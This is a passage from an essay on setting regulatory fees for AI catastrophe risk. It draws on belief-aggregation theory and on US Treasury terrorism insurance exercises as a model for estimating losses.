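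That rule suits a bet better than a catastrophe. Both economists chose to risk their money on the pillow, but most people whom an AI catastrophe would hurt never agreed to the risk. If the developer's belief determined what it owed them, they would have no say. Brunnermeier and colleagues also designed the criterion for cases where the planner knows that psychological biases have distorted some people's beliefs, and they set aside disagreements that come from different priors. They let the planner rule out beliefs known to be wrong. The safety measure would pass if the official could exclude every estimate below 0.2%, but the dispute is over whether those estimates are wrong.

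The criterion is more helpful when developers agree about the industry and disagree only about themselves. Brunnermeier and colleagues use it to defend seat-belt laws, because a driver may know the average accident rate and still think that accidents happen to other people. Suppose six developers agree that their industry has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each puts its own share at 0.1%. Those shares add up to 0.6%, so at least some of the developers are wrong, whatever the truth about AI. The official could base their premiums on an average risk of 1% each without contradicting anything they all believe.

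Gilboa and colleagues' test is for private deals, which people can take or leave. When a country decides whether to build nuclear power plants, it has to decide for everyone, and in such cases they find it natural to average people's probabilities as well as their interests. Decisions about the risk of an AI catastrophe are of this second kind, because nobody can opt out of the risk.

The theory behind this began in 1995, when Mongin showed that if society must respect every unanimous preference, and people differ in both their beliefs and their values, society's preferences have to be those of one person. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoided this result in 2004 by requiring respect for unanimity only where people agree on the probabilities, which implies that society's belief must be a weighted combination of individual beliefs. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives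 a set of axioms that only one rule satisfies, and that rule averages people's beliefs.

The difficulty remains even when people hold vaguer beliefs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a new impossibility result for more flexible kinds of preference. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that unanimity can be spurious even among people who accept the same range of probabilities. A developer and its critics might agree that the risk is between 0.01% and 25% but plan for opposite ends of that range.

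These results favour using the mean to set the fee, provided the panel members have already shared their evidence, so that Mongin's urn example no longer applies. They don't determine who belongs on the panel, so the rules for choosing its members matter more than the formula.

### What insurers could add

The official could also seek estimates from people who were not chosen for their views on AI. Since 2016, the US Treasury has run yearly exercises in which insurers estimate the losses from an imagined terrorist attack. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over several data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Carpenter and colleagues propose the same kind of exercise for AI disasters.

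Almost all insurers that sell the relevant cover, apart from the smallest, have to take part, so the Treasury cannot choose only the worried ones. More than 700 seem to have taken part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a similar exercise at the Lloyd's insurance market in 2023. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

An AI version of such an exercise would help estimate only one of the fee's two factors, the size of the loss. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, total losses, including insurers', exceeded $240 billion. If an AI exercise produced the same figure instead of $1 trillion, the fee at a 1% probability would fall from $10 billion to $2.4 billion. That is a large correction, but the panel's probability estimates differ by far more, a factor of 2,500.

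The official could also ask insurers for a probability, but they have no more experience of AI catastrophes than anyone else. Trout notes that critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers underpricing risk to win customers. A traded catastrophe bond would give a figure that investors had backed with money, but only for a smaller disaster.

Carpenter and colleagues think that having to price the risks would calm fears of AI by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. That may be true of scenarios with familiar parts, such as a cloud outage. They concede that an AI catastrophe could be global and that one disaster could set off others, which would be much harder to price.

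The terrorism programme can also recover money without predicting losses. If an attack's insured losses stay below a level set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it paid by adding a surcharge to later insurance premiums. An AI programme could do the same for moderate disasters and charge in advance only for losses too large to recover afterwards. Less of the fee would then depend on the disputed estimates. But a surcharge on the whole industry would cost careful developers as much as careless ones, and the developer that caused the disaster might no longer exist to pay it.
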